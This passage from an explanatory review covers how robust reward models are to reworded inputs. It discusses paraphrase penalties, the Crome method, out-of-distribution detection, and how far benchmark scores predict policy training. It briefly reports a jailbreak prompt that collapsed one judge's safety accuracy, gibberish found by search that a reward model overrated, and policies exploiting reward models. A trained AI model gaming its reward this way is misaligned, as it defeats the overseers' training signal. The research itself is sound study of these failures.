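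The effect also varied a lot between models. With one widely shared jailbreak prompt (a text meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests), one judge's accuracy on safety questions fell from 91 to 8 per cent, while another's rose from 91 to 96. Of the seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original questions no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who chose the model with the highest RewardBench score would therefore often have missed the most robust one.

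### Equal scores for paraphrases

Nobody can list every way an input might be unfamiliar, so Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on paraphrases alone and checked whether the benefit carried over. Their training data, HelpSteer2, has human ratings instead of ranked pairs, so this scorer doesn't learn by contrast. It learns to predict the rating, with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

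loss = (score − rating)² + α · (score − paraphrase's score)²

The penalty's weight, α, is 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 3, and the model gives it a score of 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.8. The error in the response's score adds 0.04 to the loss, while the gap between the two scores adds 1.6. Adding the paraphrase to the training data with the same rating, instead of using the penalty, would give a total loss of 0.08, so training would do little to close the gap. The penalty depends only on a difference between scores, so developers could also add it to the Bradley-Terry loss.

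The table gives accuracy in per cent on RewardBench and on the altered versions.

| Category | Standard: original | Standard: altered | With penalty: original | With penalty: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On hard chat, the penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost when questions were altered, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original questions, while accuracy on the altered ones rose by 3.6 points. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both, so its smaller loss is no advantage. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the altered questions is the better guide to quality, since models may have overfitted to RewardBench. By that measure, the gains are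 3 to 4 points in three categories.

The benefit carried over to other changes, though surprisingly it was sometimes smaller on paraphrases themselves. On hard chat, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 points to 6.4, while the average drop from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The two responses to a hard chat question often differ subtly, and a paraphrase may blur that difference, in which case training could not recover the lost accuracy.

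The new reward model also selected better responses. In Best-of-N with N = 64, the judge, Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, preferred its choices to the standard model's up to 59 per cent of the time. Among responses of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58 and 57 per cent on two sets of prompts. A policy fine-tuned on the selected responses won 52 per cent of at most 250 comparisons, so its lead could be due to chance. The researchers didn't use either reward model in reinforcement learning.

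### Crome: what should and shouldn't change a score

Teaching a scorer to ignore wording carries a risk, because a model that gives every response the same score ignores wording perfectly. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore train for both sensitivity and indifference. Their method, Crome, adds two sets of artificial pairs to ordinary preference data:

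1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the preferred response.
3. The researchers then take pairs of answers, including the rewritten ones, and attach a question that neither answer addresses. They label these pairs as ties.
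4. They keep the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original data.

The ties address side effects of the rewriting. A more accurate version of an answer may also be longer, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. When both versions are paired with an unrelated question and labeled a tie, the accuracy no longer helps, so the model has to learn that extra length alone deserves no reward. The researchers don't have to identify length, or any other superficial feature, in advance.

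Preferred pairs use the Bradley-Terry loss. For a tie with score difference d, the loss is

−½ · [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's, so including ties trains the model to keep some scores close together.

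Wu and colleagues had not released their benchmark, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and their correspondence with Wu's team. Accuracy on altered inputs rose by up to 9.1 per cent for the version of Crome that is built on Gemma 2 9B and compares two answers directly. This version beat the other methods on 21 of 23 alterations. The next table shows results from a repeat of the experiment in which a smaller open model wrote the artificial pairs. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

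| Reward model | RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.8 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome was the most accurate on altered inputs, but most of its lead over RRM already existed on the original inputs. Altering the inputs lowered the accuracy of both models by almost the same number of points. The results of the main experiment look similar, with relative losses of 19.8 per cent for Crome and 21.5 per cent for RRM. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Wu and colleagues, who used a different base model and training data.

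Srivastava and colleagues also made ties another way, by having a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping its own style. This version did best on altered inputs, but the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, so choosing by RewardBench score would again have meant choosing the less robust reward model.

In Best-of-N selection with N = 4, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28 per cent of the time and the standard reward model's choice 14 per cent. With N = 32, the figures were 45 and 22 per cent. The rest were ties. Leaving out the ties, Crome won two thirds of the comparisons at both sizes. Its advantage in these comparisons didn't grow as N increased, as it might have if the standard model had begun to over-optimise.

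### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If a reward model can't be accurate everywhere, it helps to know when not to trust it. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to determine this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small open reward model trained on English summaries and translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

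The tests measured calibration as well as accuracy. The sigmoid of the difference between two responses' scores gives the model's predicted probability that its ranking is right. If a model is well calibrated, rankings with a predicted probability of 80 per cent are right about 80 per cent of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy.

| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy | Calibration error |
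|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar summaries did more harm than unfamiliar prompts. Hong and colleagues later found a similar pattern when they tested new prompts separately from responses by new language models. LeVine and colleagues also garbled the texts by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words. With moderately garbled summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With severely garbled ones, confidence fell as well and calibration became excellent.

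Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. The model may have judged many summaries with little reference to the source text.

To detect unfamiliar inputs, LeVine and colleagues borrowed a measure from image classification called the energy score. For two responses with scores s₁ and s₂, it is

energy = −log( exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) )

High scores give low energy, which the detector treats as a sign of familiar input. The detector was weak. Given one English and one translated pair of summaries, it would identify the translated pair about 73 per cent of the time. When its threshold was set to classify 95 per cent of one group correctly, it misclassified 71 per cent of the other.

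The Bradley-Terry loss explains part of the difficulty. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 12 and 11, but the energies are −2.3 and −12.3. The detector therefore depends on a shift in scores that training does not determine. Low scores may also mean only that both responses are bad, not that the input is unfamiliar. The method would be even less suitable for policy training, because a policy that exploits the reward model produces responses with very high scores, which the detector would classify as the most familiar.

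*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses a reward model's internal features to flag when rewording has reversed the model's ranking. The classifier must be trained on examples of such reversals.

A reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 gave random text low scores, but Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found meaningless text that it scored above good reference answers. A test on random text alone would have suggested that the model handles nonsense well. A model can be accurate on average on unfamiliar text and still be fooled by inputs found through deliberate search.

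A fixed test can easily miss a rare text that the reward model overrates, but a search that uses each score to choose what to try next may find it. Wu and colleagues chose their 28 changes in advance and used the same ones to test every model. They expected changes tailored to a particular model to degrade its performance more.

Policy training is also a search for high scores, so the result means that high accuracy on reworded questions is weak evidence about what a policy will find when it optimises the score. Ordinary training won't necessarily end in nonsense, because it normally starts from fluent text and the KL penalty discourages moving far from it.

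### Better test scores and better rewards

Scorers that do about equally well on one test can perform differently on other tasks. Dou and colleagues trained two sizes of POLAR that had close results on preference tests but produced policies of different quality. Li and colleagues trained two caption heads that tied on a benchmark but differed in how well they judged hallucinations. Other researchers have measured how well test scores predict the results of training.

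*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Its scores predicted Best-of-N results well, as expected, since both tasks involve choosing among finished responses. The scores were useful but not sufficient for predicting PPO results. When the reward model and the policy came from different model families, the policy could turn out much worse than the benchmark score suggested.

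In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between a reward model's preference accuracy and the policy's improvement. They used 13 reward models to train each of four small policies, with another reward model as the gold score. The correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even though they measured accuracy on the training prompts.

One explanation is that some reward model errors matter more than others. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at the start, training first makes it even more common and can stall there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this stall, so the policy reaches the best response sooner. Preference accuracy does not distinguish this helpful error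 from harmful ones.

Shang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified policy, that reward model errors on sufficiently rare responses have little effect within a limited training time. A rare response that the reward model overrates may therefore stay rare in a short training run but become common in a longer one.

An adjusted version of preference accuracy does not count an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make such responses more common. This version usually predicted improvement better than standard preference accuracy, but both had correlations with improvement below 0.4.

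The same problem affects language models that judge two responses by writing out a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) describes two such judges with similar benchmark scores. Each was used to train a policy, and the reward rose in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. These judges generate text and are not contrastive scorers, so the results apply only indirectly to the reward models in the other cases.

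*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* offers the most detailed comparison of judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer immediately. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained both kinds to predict which of two stories a larger gold judge would prefer. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the researchers used the judges to train policies with repeated rounds of DPO on fresh stories, the judges that answered immediately led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. The average lead was 126 points on a chess-style scale, equivalent to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons.

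On pairs of human-written stories, a reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2 per cent of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3 per cent after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. During policy training, the judge had to compare stories written by the policy, which was adapting to the judge's verdicts.

The advantage of immediate answers may partly reflect the choice of gold judge, which also answers immediately and belongs to the same model family. When a different judge compared the best policies' stories, it preferred those from the immediate-answer runs in only 42 of 80 cases. A high gold rating also didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories the policy wrote at its highest rating began with the same line.
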